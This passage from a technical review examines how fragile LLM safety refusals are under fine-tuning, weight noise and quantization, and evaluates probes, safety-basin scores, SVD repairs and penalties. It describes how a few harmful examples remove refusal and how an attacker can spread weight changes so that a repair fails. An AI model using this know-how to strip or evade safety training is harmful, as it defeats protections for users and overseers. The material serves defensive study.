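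This is weaker evidence that safety survives than it sounds. A classifier given only the words of the prompts scored 83% to 85%. Probes trained on three base models, which had no safety training, scored 91% to 94%, compared with 95% to 98% for the safety-trained versions. Most of the separation comes from pretraining, so a model can keep it while losing everything that safety training added.

The probe's original cut-off did fail, classifying at most 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 measurements. The scores had shifted past the cut-off but mostly kept their order. Refusal margins would behave the same way if a perturbation lowered them all by a similar amount.

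Probe results also depend on which token is probed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) probed 138 models after benign fine-tuning. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before. At the last token before the reply, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models whose refusals had weakened.

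Lee and colleagues also looked for the layer at which they could restore refusal. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the refusal rate rose to at most 5% when they replaced the activations at layer 12, and to between 77% and 91% when they did so at layer 15. The layers above layer 15 could still produce a refusal when they received the original model's activations, even though fine-tuning had changed those layers too.

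Lee and colleagues tried to block the attack by locking layers 0 to 17, the layers up to that point, so that fine-tuning couldn't change them. Refusal again fell to 1% or less, and the point where overwriting restored it moved up to layer 27 or 28. Locking also failed to preserve refusal in the other five models. In four of the six, an attacker who could change only the top layer still reduced refusal to 13% or less.

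Low refusal did not always mean harmful replies. In Qwen2.5-14B, the attack on the top layer left refusal at 7% to 10%, but a second judge, which checks for unsafe content, flagged at most 3% of the replies. With locking, many replies restated the request and commented on its legality or ethics without using a standard refusal phrase. Locking also worked against very small attacks. Llama-3.1-8B with locked layers still refused after ten harmful examples, but not after 25.

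Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, restricted the attacker in another way, by fixing half of each LoRA addition at random values and letting training adjust only the other half. Fine-tuning still restored harmful behaviour in every trial, and they conclude that harmful directions are everywhere in weight space. This result doesn't contradict the calculation that a random push almost entirely misses a small sensitive subspace, because only the restriction was random. Within it, training could still adjust thousands of numbers for each matrix in ways that did damage.

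### A repair and its limits

If fine-tuning does its damage through a few large changes, removing them should restore refusal. The singular value decomposition splits the change to a weight matrix into components ordered by size. After a short fine-tuning attack, Lee and colleagues removed the two largest components from every matrix, and refusal returned to between 76% and 100% in four models. Removing two random components never raised it above 26%. The random components were not matched for size, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the direction or the size of the largest components made the difference.

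How well the repair worked depended on how the attacker had trained the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after the initial attack, 74% when the attack changed more of the network's matrices, and 35% when the attack also ran for longer. Neither variation was designed to defeat the repair. An attacker who knew about the repair could spread the weight change over more components, so that the two largest held 15% of its squared length instead of about 60%, and removing those two then did not restore refusal at all.

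Lee and colleagues also tested whether a defender could use the shape of the change to predict that the repair would fail. They built a detector that measures how evenly the change is spread, and set it to raise few false alarms on harmless fine-tuning. It caught 3 of 14 failures, all from the attack designed to spread the change. The failures after ordinary attacks looked no different from harmless fine-tuning.

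### How far the weights move

Lee and colleagues report the length of the change to a weight matrix, averaged over all the matrices they trained. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B and 100 harmful examples:

| Training run | Average change per matrix | Refusal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Largest components removed repeatedly during training | 0.022 | 96%, as before |
| Short ordinary attack | 0.20 | 20% or less |
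| Attack that spreads the change | 0.23 | 0% to 2% |
| Long ordinary attack | 0.70 | 20% or less |

The lengths of the original matrices aren't reported, so these changes can't be expressed as percentages. But the change per weight is small. Some of the matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, and a change of length 0.2 spread evenly over one of them alters each weight by about 0.00005. The short attack trained 224 matrices. If each moved by 0.2, the total displacement had a length of about 3. Changing each of seven billion weights by 0.001 would give a displacement 28 times as long.

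Fine-tuning Llama-2-7b-Chat for five updates displaced its weights by a total of at most about 21. Qi and colleagues don't report the distance, but this limit follows from their training settings. Their optimiser changes each weight by little more than a fixed step per update, so five updates changed each one by at most about 0.00025.

One of Lee and colleagues' control experiments comes close to measuring a response curve. They shrank the change made by the spread-out attack to 8% of its length, keeping its direction within each matrix, and refusal returned to between 94% and 98%. Along this line, the model therefore went from refusing nearly everything to refusing almost nothing as the average change per matrix grew from about 0.02 to 0.23. A tester who examined only the first 8% of this line would have found nothing wrong. By contrast, an ordinary attack shrunk to no more than 17% of its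 length still left refusal at only 48% to 78%, so a test at that distance would have revealed the danger.

The distance fine-tuning moves a model's weights doesn't alone predict how often the model will give harmful replies. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while keeping its total distance from the original weights below 1. Between 60 and 600 updates, the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88, while the share of replies an automatic judge classed as harmful rose from 8% to 73%. Training on a harmless task moved the weights farther, by more than 2. Limiting how far the activations moved worked no better, as the harmful share rose from 12% to 59% while that distance stayed about the same.

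### Failure without a predictor

These experiments show that refusal fails, but they can't show which measurement on the intact model would have predicted the failure. Qi, Hossain, Lee and their colleagues did not measure the gradient norm or curvature of a refusal loss before their attacks. Worst-case scores would also be a poor test of any such measurement, because undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all ended up between 0.86 and 0.90, so there is almost no difference to predict.

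The number of examples a model withstands varies more. Lee and colleagues trained each of their six models on 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 harmful examples, with three runs at each number. The table gives the smallest number of examples at which all three runs cut refusal to 20% or less.

| Model | Refusal before | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% to 96% | 5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91% to 93% | 5 |
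| OLMo-2-13B | 99% to 100% | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% to 99% | 25 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 99% to 100% | 25 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 99% to 100% | 25 |

A useful predictor would have to recover at least this order from the intact models. The thresholds are rough, because the tested sizes are far apart and chance affects each run. In a separate set of runs, neither five nor ten examples broke OLMo-2-13B. The two models that failed after five examples also started with the lowest refusal rates, so some of their refusal margins may already have been thin. With only six models, this pattern could easily be a coincidence.

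## Scans of weight space with random noise

Peng and colleagues propose a score based on how much random noise a model's weights can absorb before it stops refusing, and they argue that this score predicts how much damage fine-tuning will do.

### How a scan works

A one-dimensional scan takes four steps:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for every weight. Together, these numbers form a direction d.
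2. Rescale the direction layer by layer, so that in each layer i it is as long as the layer's own weights: d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) × ‖θᵢ‖.
3. Move the weights to θ + αd̂, taking 20 steps as α goes from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. At each step, give the model 80 harmful requests and count the share of replies that contain no refusal phrase.

The requests come from AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful instructions. A two-dimensional scan adds a second random direction. In a space of billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost exactly perpendicular, so the second does not need to be adjusted to make it perpendicular to the first.

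Peng and colleagues scanned four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Each kept refusing throughout a region around α = 0, called the safety basin. At the edge of the basin, the attack success rate rose almost vertically. The same shape appeared when a safety classifier replaced the keyword list and when a different set of requests was used. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter one.

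A basin can be asymmetric. Along one direction, Llama-2-7B-chat fluently answered a harmful request at α = −0.25 but refused it at α = 0.25. The released model also isn't always the safest point in its neighbourhood. When Peng and colleagues removed Vicuna's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message), some slightly perturbed copies refused more often than the unperturbed model. Small perturbations also made published jailbreak prompts less effective. Automated searches had found those prompts by testing them on the original models, so the prompts may have been fitted too closely to the exact weights.

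Twenty steps across this range are spaced about 0.05 apart in α. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02 (an illustrative figure), a step of 0.05 moves a model with seven billion weights a distance of about 84 in weight space. The short fine-tuning attack that removed Llama-3.1-8B's refusals moved its weights by only about 3. Fine-tuning can therefore remove refusals within a distance much shorter than one step of the scan.

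### The VISAGE score

VISAGE reduces a scan to a single number:

VISAGE = average of [100 − S(α)] for α between −0.5 and 0.5, where S(α) < 100

S(α) is the attack success rate at α, in percent, so a higher VISAGE score means a safer neighbourhood. The range stops at half the length of the weights because Peng and colleagues found that models broke completely beyond that point. They tried eight random directions on Llama-2-7B-chat, found that the average of three was close to the final value, and used three from then on.

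Taken literally, the condition S(α) < 100 leaves out every point at which all the attacks succeed. If two models refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside, and one basin ends at α = 0.1 and the other at α = 0.4, both models score 100. Without the condition, they would score 20 and 80. The score therefore measures the depth of a basin much better than its width, but predicting when a model will fail requires knowing the distance to the edge. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest width as a separate measure for future work.

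### VISAGE as a predictor of fine-tuning damage

The evidence that VISAGE predicts fine-tuning risk comes from two models, which Peng and colleagues trained on harmful examples and tested on all 520 AdvBench requests:

| Model | VISAGE | Attack success before | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

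The model with the higher score stayed slightly safer at every training size. However, with only two models, a meaningless score would get the order right half the time. The three training sizes add little evidence, since they compare the same pair. The attack success rate before fine-tuning also gives the right order, and it takes one evaluation instead of about sixty.

The VISAGE score does not predict the collapse. Llama 2 had the better score and still complied with 85% of requests after ten examples. A 12-point gap in VISAGE corresponded to only a 4-point gap in attack success. Some of the VISAGE gap may also be measurement error, because Peng and colleagues list Vicuna-7B-v1.5 at 73.26 in one comparison and 77.37 in another.

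VISAGE also depends heavily on the system prompt. With the same weights, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 scored 74.11 with its default prompt and 20.78 with none. Changing the prompt can also reverse a ranking. Version 0.2 of this model beat version 0.1 by 82.04 to 74.11 when each used its default prompt, but lost by 73.69 to 85.66 when both used Llama 2's prompt. The score therefore applies to a model and a prompt together, and anyone who downloads the weights can change the prompt.

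Peng and colleagues attribute fine-tuning damage to the model leaving its basin. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, saved the model after each of five passes, and plotted the saved models on a map of attack success. Each saved model was farther from the original than the one before, and the last was in the unsafe region. When the training data also included 100 safe examples, the model stayed in the safe region.

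This map uses the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights, not random ones, and leaving the basin on it means little more than becoming unsafe. The edge is much farther away in random directions. Chen and colleagues put the radius of Qwen2.5-7B's basin at about 251, roughly eighty times the distance that the short attack moved the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. These are different models, but the gap is far too large for random noise to indicate how far fine-tuning can safely go. The edge is much closer in scans along directions chosen to do damage.

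### Basins for other abilities

Peng and colleagues also tested noisy copies of Llama-2-7B-chat on multiple-choice questions in algebra, US history and US foreign policy. The scores changed gradually, and the shape of the curve varied by subject. With some noise, the model did slightly better at algebra and foreign policy. They concluded that basins are specific to safety.

Chen and colleagues found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding too. They added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, without scaling it to each layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the scores for general knowledge and mathematics didn't change at all until the noise had a standard deviation above 0.0015. The safety score held until 0.001. Coding had a softer edge:

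| Noise per weight | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.0015 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

How well safety withstood noise compared with other abilities varied by model. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-knowledge basin in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but considerably narrower in a Mistral model. Basins also grew with model size. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a smooth curve with no clear flat region, and the 32-billion-parameter model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-parameter model's.

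Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. They say Peng and colleagues measured ability with likelihoods, which give a smooth curve even where Chen and colleagues' method of marking written answers right or wrong gives a basin.

This explanation is plausible, though Peng and colleagues don't state how they scored the multiple-choice questions. If it is right, the contrast arose because they used a yes-or-no score for safety and a smoother one for ability. Chen and colleagues treated both alike, so their comparison is fairer. The slight improvements under noise may be chance, because the algebra and foreign policy tests have only 100 questions each.

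### How many directions a scan can speak for

A scan tests only a few of infinitely many directions. Chen and colleagues therefore treated each random direction as a trial that succeeds if the safety score stays unchanged. They used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate the lowest success rate compatible with the number of successes at a chosen confidence level. Using 100,000 samples, they concluded with 99% confidence that Qwen2.5-7B keeps its full safety score in more than 90% of directions at a noise level of 0.01, and in more than 65% at 0.02.

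The noise levels in this test don't fit the rest of the paper. In the scan of the same model, coding performance had already fallen to zero at a noise level of 0.006, and the basin radius estimate uses 0.003. The scale may have changed between experiments, so the finding that most random directions look alike is more trustworthy than the 0.01 figure.

Random sampling cannot rule out rare directions that fail. Even if all 100,000 samples had succeeded, the test would only have shown that fewer than about 1 in 19,000 directions fail. The directions that matter in fine-tuning are probably far rarer, because a random perturbation has almost no component in a small sensitive subspace.

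### Noise that does erode refusal

Other experiments found that noise weakens refusal even without an attacker. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) perturbed Llama-3-8B-Instruct by adding noise to its weights, adding noise to its activations, or rounding one or both to 4 bits. They scored replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, using HarmBench's own classifier, Llama Guard 3 (a model that flags unsafe text), and a search for refusal phrases. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

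| Perturbation | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, 0.05 | 9.6 | 14.2% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.10 | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |
| Activation noise, 0.12 | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |
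| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

The activation noise levels are fractions of the activations' standard deviation. Liu and colleagues don't give the unit for weight noise. The weight noise can't have a plain standard deviation of 1 or 2, because that would swamp the weights.

Much of the apparent collapse depends on the scorer. As activation noise rose from 0.10 to 0.12, the measured rate of harmful replies rose steeply under Llama Guard 3 and the phrase search but fell slightly under the HarmBench classifier. The model also got worse at ordinary text, so many of the extra replies counted as harmful were probably incoherent. An extreme case is Qwen2-7B with 4-bit weights and activations, whose perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232. Its attack success rate was 100% under the phrase search, 72% under Llama Guard 3,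 and 0% under the HarmBench classifier.

Llama 3's failure rate, as measured by the HarmBench classifier, rose from 10.7% to at most 25.7%. This is a real weakening, but training on ten examples can remove refusal almost entirely.

In Llama 3, rounding the weights to 4 bits weakened refusal more than random noise did, relative to the loss of fluency. Rounding raised perplexity only to 9.0, but the classifier labelled 21.0% of replies harmful. Noise at level 2 raised perplexity to 20.8 and the harmful share to 16.7%. In Qwen2-7B, however, 4-bit rounding slightly lowered the harmful share, from 29.7% to 27.7%.

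### Why rounding differs from random noise

Kaya's experiments help explain this difference. He took the actual rounding error E of a 4-bit model and built copies with weights W + aE, where W is the original weights. Setting a = 1 reproduces the 4-bit model, a = 0.5 applies half the error, and a = −1 reverses it. Compliance changed nearly in proportion to a, rising 4.6 percentage points per unit in Qwen2.5-3B and falling 7.2 in Llama-3.2-3B. Reversing the error changed the sign of the estimated effect in both models, although neither reversed effect was statistically significant by itself.

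Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts 5.8 points less often at half the error and 10.3 points less often at the full error. For this kind of perturbation, knowing the direction mattered more than testing at full size. A smaller perturbation in the same direction as the error would have predicted the full effect fairly well, but a full-sized random one would not, because the random controls averaged close to zero.

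An average change near zero can also hide many changes in individual replies. The 8-bit copies of Kaya's three models gave harmful replies at about the same overall rates as the originals, but the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. About as many replies became harmful as became safe, so a scan that records only the attack success rate would miss these changes.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) offers a simple formula for such changes. Suppose that rounding adds random noise with standard deviation σ to a decision with margin m. The chance that the decision flips is

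P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A decision with a margin of one σ flips 16% of the time. At two σ the chance is 2.3%, and at four σ it is about 1 in 30,000.

The study tested this on reward models, which score replies during training. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips involved margins below two σ. The formula was less accurate for language models that judge which of two replies is better. With one rounding method, it predicted that 23.6% of Qwen2.5-3B's verdicts would flip, but 37.6% did, including some with margins of three to five σ. Rounding error evidently doesn't always behave like the noise the formula assumes, so even a wide margin may not protect a refusal from it.

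The method of rounding also matters, even at the same number of bits. Kadadekar found nine compressed models in which refusal fell while text quality held up. Seven of them were among the study's eleven models compressed with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. In one of the seven, a version of Llama-3.2-1B, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the text-similarity score rose by 8.5 points. By contrast, the refusal rates of six models in Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format, changed by less than three points, as measured by a model judge.

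Knowing the quantization method isn't enough to predict its effect on safety. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused direct harmful requests 23 points less often than the original, while Kaya's AWQ copy of the same model complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original did. The two tests used different requests and different quantization software. Kaya recommends comparing each copy with its own original, since each copy has its own rounding error.

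### Where the error lands

The damage can also depend on which layer the error affects. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* describes a test that rounded the stored activations of one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the others unchanged. The table shows the share of refusals that turned into compliance when the test rounded the most sensitive layer.

| Model | Most sensitive layer | Refusals lost |
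|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 of 28 | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 of 32 | 34.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 31 of 48 | 23.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 of 42 | 5.4% |

In Qwen, the first layer accounted for most of the damage. In Yi, the sensitivity was spread widely, and rounding any one of 33 layers removed more than 10% of refusals.

The paper traces many of these losses to large differences in range between channels, the individual dimensions of a layer's activations. With 3 bits and a single scale for the whole layer, rounding divides the widest range into seven equal steps. If one outlier channel spans 70 units, each step is 10 units wide, and a channel that spans only 4 units collapses to one or two values. If refusal depends on such narrow channels, rounding erases it while leaving the large channels almost intact. Giving each channel its own scale fixes this, and it prevented more than 70% of the lost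 refusals at the most sensitive layers of Gemma and DeepSeek models. It helped less in models where refusal depended on the outlier channels.

Perplexity is a poor indicator of this kind of failure. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when its activations were stored at 4 bits, though its perplexity rose by only 3%. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity reached 31.0, but only 1.7% of its refusals turned into compliance.

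Heavy rounding can also remove much of a model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests that it had previously refused, while its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. If rounding had simply lowered the refusal margin on every request, the model would have refused fewer safe requests too.

### Stable and fragile at once

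Peng and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the best VISAGE score of their four models, while Liu and colleagues found that modest noise weakened its refusals. The two results are compatible, mainly because the tests used different requests.

The unperturbed model complied 0.38% of the time on the AdvBench requests and 10.7% of the time on the HarmBench requests, so many of its HarmBench refusals probably had thin margins. Peng and colleagues also gave the model Llama 2's protective system prompt. Under the flip formula, the same noise would almost never flip a request with a margin of four σ but would flip one in six with a margin of one σ. A set of blunt requests can therefore show a flat basin where a more varied set shows a steady loss of refusals. With 80 requests, each reply changes the compliance rate by 1.25 percentage points, so a rise of four points amounts to only three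 or four replies.

The noise levels are harder to compare because Peng and colleagues scale their noise to each layer, Chen and colleagues use the same absolute amount for every weight, and Liu and colleagues don't state their unit in *Aligned but Fragile*. With the illustrative weight size of 0.02, the noise level of 0.003 that Chen and colleagues use for Qwen2.5-7B's basin corresponds to α = 0.15, well inside the range that VISAGE covers. If the unit in *Aligned but Fragile* is a thousandth, its weight noise of 1 to 2 would also fall inside that basin. The effect at that noise level was small, at 4 to 6 points on the HarmBench classifier.

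Keyword scoring exaggerates how sharply safety drops at the edge of a basin, because it counts nonsense as a successful attack. Llama-2-7B-chat wrote fluently over most of the scanned range, but its perplexity climbed once α passed 0.4 in either direction, and at 0.5 it produced nonsense. The outer fifth of a scan may therefore show where the model stops working, and only the fluent part inside it can show where safety fails on its own.

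## From random noise to chosen directions

Unlike random noise, fine-tuning moves a model's weights in a direction that depends on the training data. The basin study that first appeared as *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers both random noise and directions chosen for the damage they do.

### Three scans at matched length

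Each scan moves the weights θ along a straight line and tests the model at points

θ + α√n · u

where u is a direction of length 1 and n is the number of weights. Random noise with a standard deviation of α has a length of about α√n, so a given α means the same distance in every scan. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7.6 billion weights, α = 0.001 is a distance of about 87.

The random scan picks the direction u at random, while the worst-case scan searches for the u that raises the loss most. The fine-tuning scan follows the line from the original weights to those of a fine-tuned model and continues past them.

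The basin is wide in random directions, so safety survives relatively large perturbations. Chen and colleagues found that safety collapses early along the path of harmful fine-tuning, while the model's other abilities survive. In the worst-case direction, the loss is already at its maximum at the smallest step they tested.

The fine-tuning scan is the most informative of the three for refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's safety and general knowledge withstand about the same amount of random noise, so noise strong enough to remove its refusals also starts to damage the abilities an attacker wants. Harmful fine-tuning removes the refusals but leaves those abilities in place. This can happen even when the training data contain no harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also found a narrower safety basin along the direction of a fine-tune on code with security flaws.

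The worst-case scan shows that the edge lies closer than the first step, but not how much closer. If that step were 87 units long, edges at 80 and 0.01 would produce the same curve. Thirteen tests, each halving the interval, would locate the edge to within about 0.01, provided that damage only increases along the line. But the worst direction can change with distance, so each test would need its own search. A search can also miss the worst direction, and then even a finer scan would put the edge too far out.

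### How far real fine-tunes travel

Chen and colleagues measured how far several real training runs moved the weights. The table compares these distances with the random-noise basin's radius of about 251.

| Training | Distance moved | Share of basin radius |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.071 | 0.03% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), one run | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| Alpaca, another run | 3.14 | 1.3% |
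| Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a released long-context version | 152 | 61% |

All four runs stayed inside the random-noise basin. The harmful run moved the weights the least, and the developer's own long-context training moved them about 2,100 times as far. Judged by distance from the basin's edge, the harmful run would have seemed the safest.

### What random noise can guarantee

Robustness to random noise does imply some protection in every direction, and randomized smoothing makes it possible to calculate how much. Let the safety score be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and let p be the average score of many copies of the model, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation σ in its weights. If someone then moves the original weights by a distance r, in any direction, the average score of noisy copies around the new point is at least

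Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Φ(z) is again the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since 90% of that curve lies below 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

The formula comes from finding the most damaging arrangement of failures. Suppose that 90% of the noisy copies around the original weights refuse and 10% comply, and that an attacker moves the weights a distance r in some direction v. This shifts the noise along v without changing its shape. The move does the most damage if all the failures lie as far as possible in that direction, which here means more than 1.28 standard deviations along v from the original weights. After the move, the failures start 1.28 − r/σ standard deviations from the new weights, so the share of noisy copies that still refuse is Φ(1.28 − r/σ). Any other arrangement of the same 10% would do less damage, so this is a lower bound on the share that refuse.

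Chen and colleagues give an example with σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9. The formula then guarantees these average scores:

| Distance moved, r | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.0038 | 0.50 |
| 0.006 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

If the limit is a score of 0.5, the guaranteed radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), or about 0.0038. In a model with 7.6 billion weights, the noise has a length of about 260, or about 68,000 times that radius. This ratio is √n / Φ⁻¹(p), which doesn't depend on σ. For a given p, making a model withstand more noise therefore increases both distances by the same factor and leaves the ratio unchanged, but the ratio is larger in models with more weights.

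A fine-tune that changes every weight by only 0.00001, 300 times less than the typical noise, moves the model by about 0.87. That is 227 times the guaranteed radius, and the guaranteed score at that distance is effectively zero. The noise is far longer in total, but it spreads over billions of directions and typically contributes only 0.003 in the direction of the fine-tune. Along that direction, the fine-tuned model is 290 standard deviations of the noise from where it started.

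All four measured training runs moved too far for the guarantee to cover them. Even the harmful run moved 0.071, which is 18 times the guaranteed radius. Chen and colleagues compare these runs with a larger guaranteed region of 0.01, but in their example the guaranteed score at that distance is 2%. To guarantee a score of 50% at 0.01 with the same noise, p would have to be about 0.9996.

The guarantee also covers only the average of the noisy copies, not the model that people download. A fine-tuned model could comply with harmful requests even if most noisy copies of it refused. A company that runs fine-tuned models for its customers could add noise before each reply, but noise of this size would make the models somewhat worse at coding. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the noise out.

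### Whether a larger basin protects against any fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning preserves earlier abilities if it stays inside the random-noise basin, and that any fine-tuning, including an attack, preserves them if it stays inside the worst-case basin. They qualify the claim about "any" fine-tuning in their appendices.

The claim about benign fine-tuning is too strong when applied to refusal. Springer and colleagues start from the observation that fine-tuning on mathematics problems can break a model's safety behaviour, and Cao and colleagues found weakened refusals in some models after benign fine-tuning. The table of distances doesn't include either study's runs, but they would have had to move the weights about eighty times as far as the longer Alpaca run did to leave a basin with a radius of 251. They much more likely stayed inside the basin and damaged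 refusal anyway.

The claim about attacks is true almost by definition. If no change to the weights smaller than some radius breaks refusal, then no fine-tune that moves the weights less than that radius can break it either. But the claim is useful only if the radius is large enough to include real attacks, and the guaranteed radius is too small for that.

Enlarging the random-noise basin does not look like a way to make the guarantee cover the harmful run either. At p = 0.9, the guaranteed radius reaches 0.071, the distance that run covered, only when σ is about 0.055. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, this noise would be almost three times as large as the weights, and the model would still have to refuse 90% of harmful requests on average. Chen and colleagues propose an optimiser that adds noise during training. If such training made a model withstand five times as much noise, the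 guaranteed radius would grow to 0.019, about a quarter of the distance needed.

Raising p instead is limited by how low a failure rate testing can confirm. Even if 100,000 noisy copies at σ = 0.003 all refused, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 19,000, so the guaranteed radius would be only about 0.012. Covering a displacement of 0.071 with the same noise would require a failure rate below 1 in 10^120, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm.

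A real model may do better than the bound, because its failures don't have to be arranged in the most damaging way. A larger basin could therefore still help against some attacks, but only tests with actual fine-tuning can show whether it does.

### The "narrow safety basin"

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, tried to identify the dangerous directions from the weights that developers release. They define the alignment direction as the difference between a safety-trained model and its base version:

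d_aligned = θ_aligned − θ_base

They also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 to 500 harmful examples and called the resulting change in the weights d_harm. Their table of tolerances shows how far models could move in each direction before safety failed, relative to the length of the weights:

| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.1287 | 0.0099 | 13 |
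| Qwen-2 | 0.6594 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.3069 | 0.0046 | 67 |

They call this long, thin region a narrow safety basin. The ratios are rough because Llama-2's tolerance in the harmful direction is about one step on maps with 100 steps between −0.5 and 0.5. They scored responses by checking for refusal phrases, which can also inflate the failure rate because incoherent output may be counted as a failure to refuse.

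Longer moves are safer along the alignment direction only up to a point, and the sign of the move matters. Subtracting all of d_aligned from a safety-trained model gives back the base model, which has had no safety training.

In the version published at AAAI, an AI conference, Yang and colleagues make the broader claim that perturbations orthogonal (at a right angle) to the alignment direction rapidly compromise safety. In a model with seven billion weights, one dimension is parallel to d_aligned and all the others are orthogonal to it. Nearly every random direction is therefore almost orthogonal to it, yet Llama-2-7B-chat keeps refusing under substantial random noise. So most orthogonal directions must be fairly harmless.

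Yang and colleagues report figures that support this. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are orthogonal. The average cosine with the alignment direction was 0.00063 for harmful directions and 0.0085 for random ones, corresponding to angles of 89.96 and 89.5 degrees. Both kinds of direction are nearly orthogonal to alignment, but only the harmful kind is dangerous at short range.

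They take the smaller cosine of the harmful directions as a sign that the alignment direction encodes safety. But their random baseline is oddly high. Two random directions in seven billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00001, and the value they report is some 700 times larger. Their baseline probably averages over much smaller pieces of the network, and the gap between the two figures may come from the method of calculation. Compared with the theoretical baseline, the harmful directions are slightly less orthogonal to the alignment direction than random ones.

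The dangerous orthogonal directions are the few in which harmful fine-tuning moves the weights. This is why the formal definition of the narrow safety basin uses d_harm as its second axis rather than an arbitrary orthogonal direction. The harmful updates are also fairly concentrated. Yang and colleagues measured each weight matrix's effective rank, the sum of its singular values divided by the largest one, which is low when a few components dominate. It averaged 179 for harmful updates and about 700 for the alignment difference, out of a maximum of about 4,000.

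### Direction or distance

The defence in *AsFT* does not single out those few directions. It adds a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

L = L_task + λ‖C⊥ΔW‖²

ΔW is the change to the weights, C⊥ΔW is the part of it orthogonal to the alignment direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Even an update with a cosine of 0.0085 with the alignment direction has more than 99.99% of its squared length in the orthogonal part. The penalty therefore treats harmful and harmless changes almost equally, and is close to a penalty on total distance, λ‖ΔW‖².

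In practice, Yang and colleagues apply the penalty to each weight matrix separately. They use a shortcut to calculate the part of the update along the alignment direction, multiplying the update by d dᵀ / ‖d‖, where d is the alignment difference for that matrix. This scales different parts of the update by factors that average ‖d‖ divided by the number of rows. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with weights of about 0.02 has a length of about 82, and the alignment difference should be shorter than that. The average factor is then below 0.02, so nearly all of a typical update remains subject to the penalty.

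The defence did reduce harm. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to sort news articles by topic, using 1,000 examples of which a tenth were harmful. The share of unsafe replies to new harmful requests depended on λ:

| λ | Unsafe replies | Accuracy on the news task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 84.3% |
| 0.1 | 7.2% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 4.0% | 84.3% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 81.9% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 74.5% |

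A plain distance penalty could produce the same pattern, because a weak one would still let the model learn an easy task and a strong one would prevent both harmful and useful learning. When harmful examples made up 60% of the data, the defence at its usual strength still left 22% of replies unsafe, compared with 64.4% without it.

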